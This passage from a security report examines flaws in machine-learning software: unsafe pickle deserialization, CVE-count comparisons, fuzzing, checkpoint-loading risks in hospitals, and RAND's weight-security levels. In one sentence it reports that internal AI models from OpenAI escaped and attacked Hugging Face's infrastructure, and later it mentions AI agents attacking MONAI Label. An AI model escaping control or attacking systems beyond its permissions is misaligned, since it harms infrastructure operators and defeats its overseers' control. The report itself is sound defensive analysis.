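Oligo traced some of the copying directly. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Someone who adapts such a file for its speed may never examine how it handles messages.

The evidence for copying doesn't cover all six projects. Oligo doesn't show that vLLM's developers took their code from Meta, or that NVIDIA's or Microsoft's developers copied anyone. The Hacker News calls the flaw in Meta's software the "root cause", but it was only the first case Oligo found. Developers could have made the same mistake separately, because recv_pyobj is easy to use and, according to Oligo, documentation rarely warns about functions like it. Searching for copies of a vulnerable file would find only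 some of the affected projects.

The fixes also differ in strength. Meta and Modular removed pickle from the messages, so a stranger can no longer name a function for the server to run. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The server can then reject messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who breaks into a machine that holds the key can still produce valid messages.

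Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News says that it isn't fixed and that the developers addressed it by changing the default engine. Those descriptions are compatible, because the change protects users of the new engine but doesn't protect people who kept the old one, such as those who never upgraded.

SGLang and Sarathi-Serve were still vulnerable in November 2025, and it is unclear whether their developers have since finished fixing them. SGLang matters more to most people because its developers list xAI, LinkedIn, Google Cloud and several universities among its users. Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, may have few users, but others can still copy its code. Neither flaw had a CVE, so a tool that searches only for CVEs would have missed both.

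Oligo also searched the internet for the distinctive bytes that begin a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of open ports. It judged that some clearly belonged to inference servers in operational use. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and many programs that use it never unpickle a message, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI servers. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, but its report on ShadowMQ describes no criminal use of these flaws.

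### LMCache and llama.cpp in 2026

The same combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and missing authentication turned up again in October 2026 in LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for reuse. LMCache can run as a separate server that several workers share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that JFrog had found a way to take over this server with a single message. JFrog scored the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, at 9.8.

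The server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type, so the check gave no protection. The flaw first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta fixed Llama Stack and several months after vLLM's flaw became public.

LMCache's default was safer than one would expect from this score, because the server listened only on localhost, where attackers on other machines couldn't reach it. But as with Ray, the developers' own example removed this protection. It made the server listen on every network interface when run on Kubernetes, so an operator who copied it got an open port. The project's official containers (packages that include a program and everything it needs) also ran the server as root, so an attacker who used the open port got root privileges inside the container.

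LMCache had no fix when JFrog published the flaw on October 7. A fix was available in version 0.5.6 by October 16, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The developers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. They also changed the example deployments to listen on localhost and stopped running the containers as root. These changes are more thorough than adding a warning, because each still helps if another fails. A GitHub user had reported six other problems in LMCache on October 6, including access to other customers' cached data, but the maintainers had not confirmed them when The Hacker News published its article.

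Removing pickle doesn't by itself make an open port safe, as a flaw in llama.cpp shows. The project's remote server lets one computer use another's memory and processor to run a model. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), published on November 26, describes how anyone who could connect to this server could write to parts of its memory that should have been off limits. An attacker could request the starting address of a block of memory, then send a command to copy data to a location before that block. The server didn't stop the copy if the destination was an array with no elements.

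An attacker could use this to crash the server or possibly run code on it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and build b12658 fixes it. At the time of publication, CISA had not listed it as exploited, and public databases contained no working exploit. The faulty command involves no Python objects, so banning pickle would not have prevented the flaw. Authentication would have kept strangers from sending the command, but a worker with valid access could still have sent it until the developers corrected the memory check.

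## Is machine-learning software measurably less secure than other software?

Nobody has shown that machine-learning software has more security flaws than other software of similar size, age and purpose. Researchers have found thousands of flaws in it, some of them basic. But most comparisons count CVEs, and these counts depend heavily on how hard people search and on what developers agree to record.

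### MLflow and Jenkins

The best-known comparison comes from JFrog, which sells security products. In November 2024 the company reported that the tracking tool MLflow had received 15 critical CVEs in two years, while Jenkins, a long-established program for building and testing software, had received two. JFrog attributes the difference to the immaturity of machine learning as a field.

JFrog's researchers spent a few months looking for flaws in open-source machine-learning projects and reported 22 in 15 projects. Some were mistakes that experienced web developers know well. In Weave, a tool for evaluating language-model applications, a user with few privileges could read any file on the server, including one that held administrators' keys. In Mage, which builds data pipelines, a user whose account had been deleted could still open a command terminal on the server until their login token expired,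 by default 30 days after its creation.

These flaws are serious, but JFrog didn't report a similar search of ordinary projects, so we can't tell whether 22 flaws in 15 projects is a lot. MLflow and Jenkins make a better comparison, since both are servers that teams use to manage their work. But Jenkins is much older, so its developers have had more time to remove simple mistakes. A young web tool from another field might be no more secure than MLflow. Jenkins's CVE total also depends on whether it includes plug-ins, which provide many of Jenkins's features and have their own CVEs.

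### Why numerical code fails on odd shapes and sizes

Frameworks also have memory-access flaws that are rare in web tools. People use PyTorch and TensorFlow from Python, but the arithmetic happens in kernels, which are compiled routines that developers usually write in C or C++. These languages are fast partly because they don't automatically check that a program stays inside the memory it has reserved.

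A computer stores a table of numbers as one long row and records the table's shape separately. To reach the third row of a table with ten columns, a kernel skips 20 numbers. If the recorded shape has 1,000 rows but the memory holds only ten, the kernel reads or overwrites whatever is past the end. An empty table has no first number to read, and a size of zero can make the program divide by zero.

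Very large sizes also cause errors. A table with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns has 4,294,967,296 entries, one more than the largest number a 32-bit counter can hold. The counter wraps around to zero, which is called an integer overflow, so the program may reserve no memory and then start writing four billion numbers. *vLLM — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, an online list, includes a related flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-53923, in which vLLM stored a 64-bit array size in a smaller integer and wrote past the end of a block of memory on the graphics chip.

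A check could prevent most of these errors, but the Python and C++ parts of a framework may each rely on the other to do it. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch function that looks up rows in a table and combines them. When the main input was a simple list, a second input had to be one too, but the C++ code didn't check this. Another part of PyTorch had a check, but it was missing a pair of parentheses, so it could accept positions beyond the end of a shared block of memory.

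The program often crashes, which is a nuisance for a researcher but can cut off every user of a shared server. Sometimes it uses the wrong numbers and gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. In the worst case, an attacker who controls the sizes can read or change other parts of memory. The attacker needs a way to supply those sizes, such as a model file or a request to a server. An application that checks its inputs may block the attempt.

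### Thousands of flaws in five frameworks

For *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched the code histories of five frameworks and libraries for words such as "crash" and "overflow", then checked the results by hand. They studied 3,049 vulnerabilities from over 10,360 code changes, along with 443 CVEs.

The vulnerabilities fell into seven categories of root cause. Poor control of resources, such as memory and arrays, accounted for 950 cases, and wrong calculations for 418. The other categories were poor coordination of parallel work, missing protection, mishandled unusual cases, unchecked input or output, and breaches of coding rules.

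The researchers define a vulnerability broadly, including ordinary crashes and even code that never runs, so many of the 3,049 would be useless to an attacker. But they used the same method for all five projects, so their data show how poorly CVEs track the problems developers fix. The last column below shows their figures divided by the amount of C, C++ and Python code in each project.

| Software | CVEs by January 2023 | Vulnerabilities found in code history | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines |
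|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 | 73 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 | 40 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 | 11 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 | 105 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 | 23 |

Caffe, an older framework, had no CVEs but the most vulnerabilities for its size. TensorFlow had 407 times as many CVEs as PyTorch, but only ten times as many vulnerabilities in its code history. Even the tenfold figure may overstate the difference, because the researchers tuned their search words on TensorFlow's security advisories. They used TensorFlow's because the other four projects kept none.

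*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the same mismatch. It identified 596 vulnerabilities in five Python libraries, and integer overflow was the most common type, with 135 cases. PyTorch had 75 of the 596, but the researchers could find no CVE for it at the time.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

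Fuzzing means automatically running a program on many malformed or unusual inputs and watching for crashes. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzer of the same name for the kernels of TensorFlow and PyTorch. The C++ code declares the type of data each kernel takes, so IvySyn could generate inputs of the right type with unusual contents, such as arrays with random dimensions or extreme values.

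IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels and crashed 184 of them. For 135 of these, it also wrote a short Python program that caused the crash, proving that someone could reach the flaw without touching the C++ code. Arrays with random dimensions caused 46 of the 135 crashes, more than any other kind of input. The frameworks' developers confirmed and fixed 61 new vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVEs. Google was already fuzzing TensorFlow with its own tool, so these flaws had gone undetected in earlier testing.

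Static analysers examine code without running it. A second study, *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, tested five popular ones on 410 known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch and two smaller libraries. The tools found five, or about 1.2% (the paper miscalculates this as 0.01%). They didn't recognise TensorFlow's own commands for checking data and couldn't follow a value from a user's call into the compiled code.

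Lipp and colleagues had earlier found that such tools detected between 20% and 53% of the known vulnerabilities in 27 ordinary projects. The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 410 vulnerabilities include faults in logic and performance, while the researchers had set three of the five tools to report only security problems. Still, a clean result from one of these analysers is very weak evidence that a framework is secure.

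### AI-assisted searches

Language models have since made static analysis of frameworks much more useful. Yang and Lin's team built PHOENIX, which uses a language model to compare the properties that PyTorch's Python code guarantees for an array with those that its C++ and graphics-chip code requires. PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, and 31 were real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and had accepted 20 of the team's fixes by July 2026. On the same code, Bandit, a standard analyser for Python, raised 172 alarms and found one bug, and the Clang analyser for C and C++ raised 218 and found none. Some of the bugs PHOENIX found don't affect security and only made PyTorch slow or gave misleading error messages.

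The team also ran two fuzzers that use language models. The two fuzzers found 20 bugs in total, only one of which was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. The number of known flaws in PyTorch therefore depends partly on which methods people have tried.

Other searches keep finding flaws in frameworks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, used one language model to study the results of each test and another to write the next. They found 104 new bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 14 of which received CVEs. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 more in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework. Most were memory errors with no visible symptoms. Researchers now fuzz inference servers too. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) lists crashes, wrong answers and interference between users' requests among the failures such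 tests can catch.

AI agents can also take a published flaw and look for the same mistake in other software. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, started from eight known flaws and found over 20 new ones, four of which had CVEs by May 2026. One of the known flaws, in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models, let a user make the program load a malicious file. The agents found the same weakness in a similar tool, ms-swift, although its code reached the unsafe load through a different code path.

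Dong and colleagues also collected 688 repositories of AI software and 251 published vulnerabilities, all of which were in just 18 projects. Some of the other projects may be safer, but many have probably had little scrutiny.

### Current CVE counts

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the code size and number of CVEs for six popular programs. The last column is calculated by dividing the paper's figures.

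| Software | Lines of code | CVEs | CVEs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 1,900,000 | 439 | 23.1 |
| vLLM | 146,000 | 31 | 21.2 |
| Triton Server | 78,000 | 7 | 9.0 |
| ONNX | 128,000 | 4 | 3.1 |
| PyTorch | 2,400,000 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Transformers | 615,000 | 4 | 0.7 |

vLLM received its first CVE in January 2025 and had 27 by March 29, 2026, according to Akaoma's *vllm CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*. By early July it had 50, 15 of which had appeared since June 17. Some of the flaws may be new, because vLLM's developers made about 7,500 changes to the code in a year. But the 15 CVEs in three weeks seem more likely to come from people searching harder for flaws than from a sudden drop in the code's quality.

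CVE counts rose for software of every kind in 2026. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade and found that the number of new vulnerabilities more than doubled that year, as AI agents became good at finding them. People also reported several times as many severe bugs that had sat in widely used code for ten years or longer. We would therefore expect more CVEs in machine-learning software even if its code had not become worse.

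Even the current number of reported PyTorch vulnerabilities is uncertain. stack.watch's *Pytorch Linux Foundation Pytorch* lists 14 CVEs from 2022 to 2025, while Radical Notion's *Linux Foundation pytorch Vulnerabilities* lists 31. A second Radical Notion page, *PyTorch torch Vulnerabilities*, lists 12 CVEs for the same software under a different name, and the two lists may overlap. Corgea, a security company, lists 45 advisories, including a withdrawn one with a score of 9.8. PyTorch's developers don't control the total, because outside organizations can also assign CVE numbers to its flaws. VulDB, an outside vulnerability database, assigned one of them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-4538*.

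### How two equally flawed projects get different counts

Suppose projects A and B each contain 100 security flaws. Project A pays bounties, so researchers search it closely and find 60. Its developers accept 54 of these as vulnerabilities and request a CVE for each. Project B attracts less attention, and researchers find only 20 flaws. Its security policy puts 14 of them out of scope, as PyTorch's does for flaws in its distributed features. The other six receive CVEs.

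Project A now has nine times as many CVEs as project B. But if the developers of both projects fix every flaw they have accepted, A will have 46 flaws left and B will have 94, so someone who chose the project with fewer CVEs would get the less secure one.

Something similar seems to have happened with TensorFlow and PyTorch. IvySyn crashed 103 of the 412 TensorFlow kernels it tested and 81 of the 747 PyTorch kernels. But PyTorch had one CVE by January 2023, and stack.watch lists none for the rest of that year, so TensorFlow must have received nearly all of IvySyn's 39 CVEs.

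TensorFlow's higher crash rate is also misleading. TensorFlow may shut itself down when one of its internal checks fails unexpectedly, which PyTorch does not do. Of the 86 TensorFlow crashes that IvySyn could reproduce from Python, 56 were such shutdowns. An attacker could use them to stop a service, but not to take over its memory. Excluding these shutdowns, IvySyn reproduced crashes in about 7% of the kernels it tested in each framework.

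The PyTorch crashes were, if anything, more dangerous. Christou and colleagues judged that 19 of the 29 invalid memory accesses in PyTorch could help an attacker read or change memory, compared with eight of 26 in TensorFlow. These results don't support a ratio of 407 to one, though they come from one early tool that skipped many kernels, so they don't prove that the two frameworks were equally secure.

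### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would compare programs of similar age that do similar jobs, and divide the number of flaws found by the amount of code and the effort spent searching. IvySyn came close for two frameworks by testing each kernel for up to 20 minutes on identical machines. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison between a framework and other software, such as a video-processing library. That comparison would need more than the same tool for both, because ordinary static analysers miss most flaws in frameworks and would make them look safer than they are.

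A study comparing the two kinds of software would have to decide whether to count flaws in the packages a project relies on as well as those in its own code. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Half of the vulnerabilities in those packages had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. They also tended to be more severe. This comparison, one of the few direct ones in the field, supports the claim that machine-learning software is less secure.

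However, many of the packages are general tools, and 94 of the 482 come with Python itself. A flaw can stay hidden for five years only in a package that is at least that old, so the result may partly reflect the age of the packages. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) likewise traced some of the most severe vulnerabilities in machine-learning repositories to general software such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. These flaws endanger users of machine-learning software, but they don't show that its developers are careless.

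Time to fix would show how well developers respond once they know about a flaw. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 vulnerabilities in Python packages. Developers fixed about 41% of them only after the flaw became public, with a median delay of two months. These figures could serve as a baseline for machine-learning projects, but dates in public records can be unreliable. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) notes that a fixed version sometimes came out before the listed disclosure date, which makes the delay hard to calculate. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the time to fix in 2026, despite a large increase in new reports.

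The last measure is the share of flaws that attackers use. Radical Notion found public attack code for 17 of its 31 PyTorch CVEs, but none was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because even if attackers used one flaw in 50, we would expect fewer than one exploited flaw among 31. A few flaws can also cause most of the harm. Attackers took over hundreds of Ray clusters through a single disputed CVE, which a count of undisputed flaws would leave out.

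## What changes when the deployment is sensitive?

A deployment is sensitive if someone who breaks into its software could do serious harm. In a hospital, the harm might be leaked medical records or a delayed diagnosis. Military and intelligence systems hold secrets that foreign governments will spend years trying to steal. At a power or water company, an attacker may put people in danger just by stopping a program. An AI developer's unreleased model is sensitive because its weights are the product of the whole training effort, and the developer can't take them back once somebody has copied them.

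Organisations with sensitive deployments often run the same flawed software as everyone else. A flaw does more damage when the training process can reach valuable data, the software has high privileges, fixes arrive slowly, or models come from outside the organisation.

### Four conditions that make a flaw worse

Training needs data, so a machine that runs experimental code often has access to an organisation's most valuable files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), says that Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023. The data included backups of employees' computers, with passwords and keys, and over 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft's AI researchers had meant to share training material from a cloud storage account, but their access token opened much more of the account, so people could read the backups without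 exploiting a software flaw.

High privileges make any break-in worse. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left their Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password. Such a console can control every program on a cluster, so an intruder who finds one may not need to attack the programs separately. Many of the Ray clusters that criminals took over ran with root privileges.

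Patching is often slow where somebody has to approve each change. On many government networks, officials accredit, or approve, a system in a particular configuration, and an update may require new tests. Makers of medical devices face similar checks. These checks catch updates that would break something, but they also give attackers more time. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, whose victims included hospitals, attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. RAND puts their reported earnings at $5.9 million. Not all the victims were on accredited networks, so the case shows the risk of old software in general. Approval can move faster when it has to, as when US civilian agencies got three days to fix Ray.

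Few hospitals or ministries can train a large model from scratch, so most start from someone else's. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, described earlier, would have appealed to these organisations because the real model removes personal details from text. Choosing a publisher carefully helps, but it doesn't protect users if someone breaks into the hub itself. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI models from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026.

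### A hospital loads a stranger's checkpoint

Suppose a hospital imaging team wants a model that outlines liver tumours on CT scans. To save time, the team downloads a checkpoint shared by a stranger and plans to adapt it. The team uses MONAI, an open-source toolkit for AI in medical imaging, on a server that also holds several years of patients' scans. The example is hypothetical, but MONAI does have security flaws.

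The team first downloads the file, assuming that people who share models are colleagues. An ordinary checkpoint does nothing while it sits on the disk, so the attacker has only got a file onto the hospital's machine. MONAI also uses bundles, packages that can combine weights with settings and code, which can be dangerous earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) describes a MONAI function that unpacked private bundles from an NVIDIA catalogue without checking the file paths inside them. A malicious bundle could write files outside its own folder, perhaps over a script that the server runs later. The hospital could have stopped the attack at this step by requiring staff to first open new files on a separate machine with no patient data.

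Next, the team loads the checkpoint. MONAI's developers had turned on PyTorch's restricted loading mode in one part of the toolkit but not in the part that loads checkpoints for training. That was reasonable for researchers resuming their own runs, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) notes that users commonly load models downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face to save training time and money. In MONAI versions before 1.5.1, the attacker's program could run with all the rights of the team's account. Version 1.5.1 or a restricted load would have blocked it. The flaw's severity score of 8.8 was calculated as if no user action were needed, although somebody has to load the file.

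Checking the checkpoint alone would not have been enough. NVD's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025) describes a second flaw, in MONAI's data-handling code. A function automatically unpickled the contents of any entry whose name ended in a certain way, so an attacker could also have used a shared dataset. The person who reported the flaw seems to have expected MONAI's developers to reject it as out of scope, and argues in the report that medical professionals "may not pay enough attention to security issues" (reprinted in *CVE-2025-58757*, a page by the security company Kodem). The reporter offers only a personal impression as evidence, but doctors who use a toolkit can hardly be expected to audit its loading functions.

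Once the attacker's program is running, it can reach the scans because the team has kept the research habit of letting every job on a server read every file. Medical image files often include the patient's name and date of birth, so the intruder can also identify the patients. If the job's account can change files, the intruder could alter the scans or encrypt them and demand a ransom. To prevent this, the hospital could give the job read-only access to just the images it needs, with the names removed.

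The intruder still has to get the scans out. Researchers install packages and download models all the time, so their machines usually have open internet access. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58756*, a page by another security company, recommends limiting outbound connections to known model registries. That would block a connection to the attacker's own server, but if a registry accepts uploads, the intruder might send the scans to an account there. An internal copy of the approved models would close that route too.

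Finally, the intruder may use the server to reach the hospital's other systems. The team has assumed the local network is safe, and may have saved the image archive's passwords on the server. Separate accounts and a separate network for the server would limit the damage.

SentinelOne also advises users to run MONAI in isolated containers or virtual machines without access to sensitive data. The team can't train on patients' scans that way, but it can open the checkpoint there, save only the weights in safetensors format, and move that file to the training server. This separation is probably the most valuable measure in this example, because it works even if MONAI has a flaw that nobody has found or fixed.

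The MONAI advisories describe demonstrations, not attacks on hospitals. But the AI agents' attack on MONAI Label, a companion program for labelling scans, showed that attackers are interested in such software.

### The MONAI fix that nobody had made

A hospital that had installed every update could still have been exposed. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026) described another pickle flaw in Auto3DSeg, the part of MONAI that automatically trains models to outline structures in 3D scans. The original advisory claimed that version 1.5.2, released on January 29, had fixed the flaw.

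MONAI had not fixed the vulnerability. Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW* reprints a later report showing that nobody had changed the relevant file since July 2024. The advisory had pointed to an unrelated repair for unpacking archives, which is also the only security fix in MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2*. The vulnerable function checked the object it loaded only after pickle had rebuilt it, which was too late to stop malicious code from running.

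Version 1.6.0 contains the real fix. According to MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0*, Auto3DSeg now saves its state as JSON, although users can turn pickle back on with an environment variable. The developers also turned pickle off by default in the function that reads NumPy image arrays, where it had always been on. Kodem's *GHSA-WG9G-W2J2-8PGR* notes that another part of MONAI already read such arrays safely, so the developers had probably overlooked this one.

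Public records can be wrong in the other direction too. NVD's page on the flaw in MONAI's data handling still states that no fixed version was known at the time of publication. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists that flaw among three that the release fixed. A hospital that spends months approving each update needs to know which updates contain the fix, and in MONAI's case the only reliable way to find out was to look at the code.

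### The limits of an isolated network

Many organisations respond to these risks by putting their most sensitive machines on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. This isolation is very effective against some of the attacks in this report. The criminals in both ShadowRay campaigns connected to Ray servers over the internet, which would have been impossible if the servers had been air-gapped. An intruder inside such a network would also find it much harder to send stolen scans out.

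Even on an isolated network, people have to bring in models, data and updates, often on a USB drive. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which identified 17 malware frameworks that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state-backed attackers in every case. Almost half of the malware exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone inserted the device. An attacker with a malicious checkpoint doesn't need such a flaw, because staff carry the file in and open it on purpose.

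Isolation also does little to protect the isolated machines from one another. If a team running PyTorch or Ray relies on isolation instead of authentication, a single malicious file could give an attacker control of the whole cluster. The attacker may not be able to steal anything, but could delete data, stop a service or change a model's weights so that the model makes mistakes.

The separation is rarely perfect either. One expert told RAND that automated tests on Secret and Top Secret networks had found unintended communication about 300 times a year. The figure comes from one person, and RAND doesn't say how many networks it covers, so it can't be turned into a failure rate. But it shows that even the operators of highly protected networks have to keep testing whether those networks are still isolated.

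Isolation leaves known flaws open for longer because updates have to go through the same checks as any other file. Staff can get fixes sooner by bringing files in more often, but this gives attackers more chances. Although isolation protects well against strangers on the network, it is therefore a poor reason to keep using pickle files, and an isolated network needs strict rules about file formats more than an ordinary one does.

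### Protecting unreleased weights

An AI developer has a harder problem than a hospital because the research software has to load the developer's most valuable file, the model weights. Encrypting the weights on disk helps if someone steals the disk. But an inference server normally needs the decrypted weights in memory to answer requests, so an attacker who can run code inside the server may be able to copy them.

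RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for this problem. Drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts, it lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. It also defines five security levels, based on the attackers each level should be able to stop. The table gives some of the software requirements added at each level. Every level also includes the requirements of the levels before it.

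| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of RAND's requirements for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Review a program's reputation before using it |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Follow NIST's guidelines for secure development and review suppliers' security |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of software and let very little outside code touch the weights |
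| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Run only programs on an allowlist, with strong evidence of how each was built |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Use only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

A typical research stack would have difficulty meeting level 3 or higher. RAND judges that PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA (NVIDIA's software for computing on graphics chips) "can have sprawling dependencies or be too flexible to be reliably secure". Researchers value that flexibility, so a developer probably needs one stack for experiments and a much smaller one for handling its best weights.

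A training run may also save many checkpoints, and a researcher may make a temporary copy of the model and forget it. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Because the largest models take up terabytes, a developer can also slow theft by using hardware to limit how fast data leaves the building. At one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte model would take almost three years to steal. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work.

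The levels reflect expert judgement rather than guarantees established by testing. The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

They did agree on confidential computing as the next step. This technique keeps data in a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that even the most advanced versions rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the model's weights. It proposes a single device built only to hold and run the model, with as few ways in as possible.

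The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most state-backed attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, which show that weights can leak without a sophisticated break-in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

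Several projects have built on RAND's levels. RAND has extended them to algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient, and lists 44 ways to steal such insights. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of over 50 participants, including AI developers, chip makers and data centre operators, working on a standard for level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous.

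In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can build level 5 facilities with existing technology, but only for running models that are already trained. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Most companies would find these conditions impractical, and RAND recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Because fixed software is hard to patch, the plan depends on small, purpose-built programs and on mathematical proofs that the most important parts work correctly, a standard that almost no research software meets.

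### What the law requires

RAND's levels are voluntary, and so is the main US guidance. In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which adapts its general advice on secure software development to AI. NIST advises developers to protect weights and training data from unauthorised access and to check outside models for malicious content before using them. It wrote the guidance under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidance is still available, but it binds an organisation only if a contract or another rule requires compliance.

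SP 800-218A covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems. The imaginary hospital could use it while adapting the checkpoint, but would need other guidance to run the finished model on a ward.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and entered into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, its schedule has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main security requirements for products apply from December 11, 2027.

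Duties under the law for open-source code depend on how people supply it. A researcher who publishes code without any commercial activity does not have a manufacturer's duties. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is responsible for the security of the whole product. It must choose components carefully, report any flaws it finds in them to their maintainers, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use without selling them, such as some foundations, have lighter duties and don't face fines.

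A company that ships PyTorch or MONAI in a product can't rely on a warning in the software's documentation to meet its own duties. The law can't make an unpaid maintainer write a fix, so the company may have to write one itself. This is a sensible way to divide the work, since the company earns money from the product and the researcher may have moved on.

The Act also leaves out some of the most sensitive uses. It doesn't apply to medical devices already covered by the EU's own rules for them, or to products made exclusively for defence or national security. A hospital that only uses research code internally isn't a manufacturer under the Act, because it doesn't put a product on the market. The hospital still has to protect patients' data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and many hospitals and energy companies must manage security risks under the NIS2 Directive, an EU law on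 essential services. Those laws require appropriate protection but don't mention pickle files or open Ray ports, so the hospital has to work out what protection a downloaded checkpoint needs.

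## How do organisations set their tooling apart from academic and commercial stacks?

An organisation that doesn't want to run research code as released has three options. It can extend the open code to suit its own work, as the US Defense Department does in a testing programme called JATIC. It can pay for a supported build, a version of open software that a company packages, tests and repairs, such as NVIDIA AI Enterprise. Or it can build a separate stack for one purpose, as Apple did for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The table compares what each organisation changes in these three examples.

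| | JATIC | NVIDIA AI Enterprise | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Contractors and public projects | NVIDIA, for paying customers | Apple |
| Dependencies | Few in the shared parts, many underneath | Mostly the usual ones, in versions NVIDIA chose | Only what the service needs |
| Interfaces | Shared protocols | Stable within each supported branch | One narrow service |
| Authentication | Left to the surrounding platform | Depends on the component | Devices check each server's software |
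| Patch promise | Bug fixes, with no stated period | Security fixes for a stated period | Apple's own responsibility |
| Provenance | Public packages with checksums | Packages from NVIDIA's own catalogue | A public log of the software in use |

Apple started from a threat model. JATIC's founders were trying to solve a different problem.

### What JATIC set out to fix

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) and issued a call for test software in November 2022, according to Intelligence Community News. Defence programmes had been developing their own test tools, with "limited guarantees of software interoperability or maturity", according to *CDAO JATIC* by Kitware, a software company with a contract under the programme.

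CDAO's 2024 briefing *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* says JATIC aims to bring existing test work into the department by increasing that work's "maturity and usability". It names three key problems, none of which is software security: the department's AI testers lack maturity and specialist knowledge, tools are hard to scale across its many environments and missions, and few tools reproduce realistic operating conditions.

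The office did consider security. The briefing divides testing into four kinds and puts security under "systems integration", which covers how a model works inside a larger system. JATIC covers only tests of the model itself, at first for image classification and object detection, so someone else is supposed to test the system's security.

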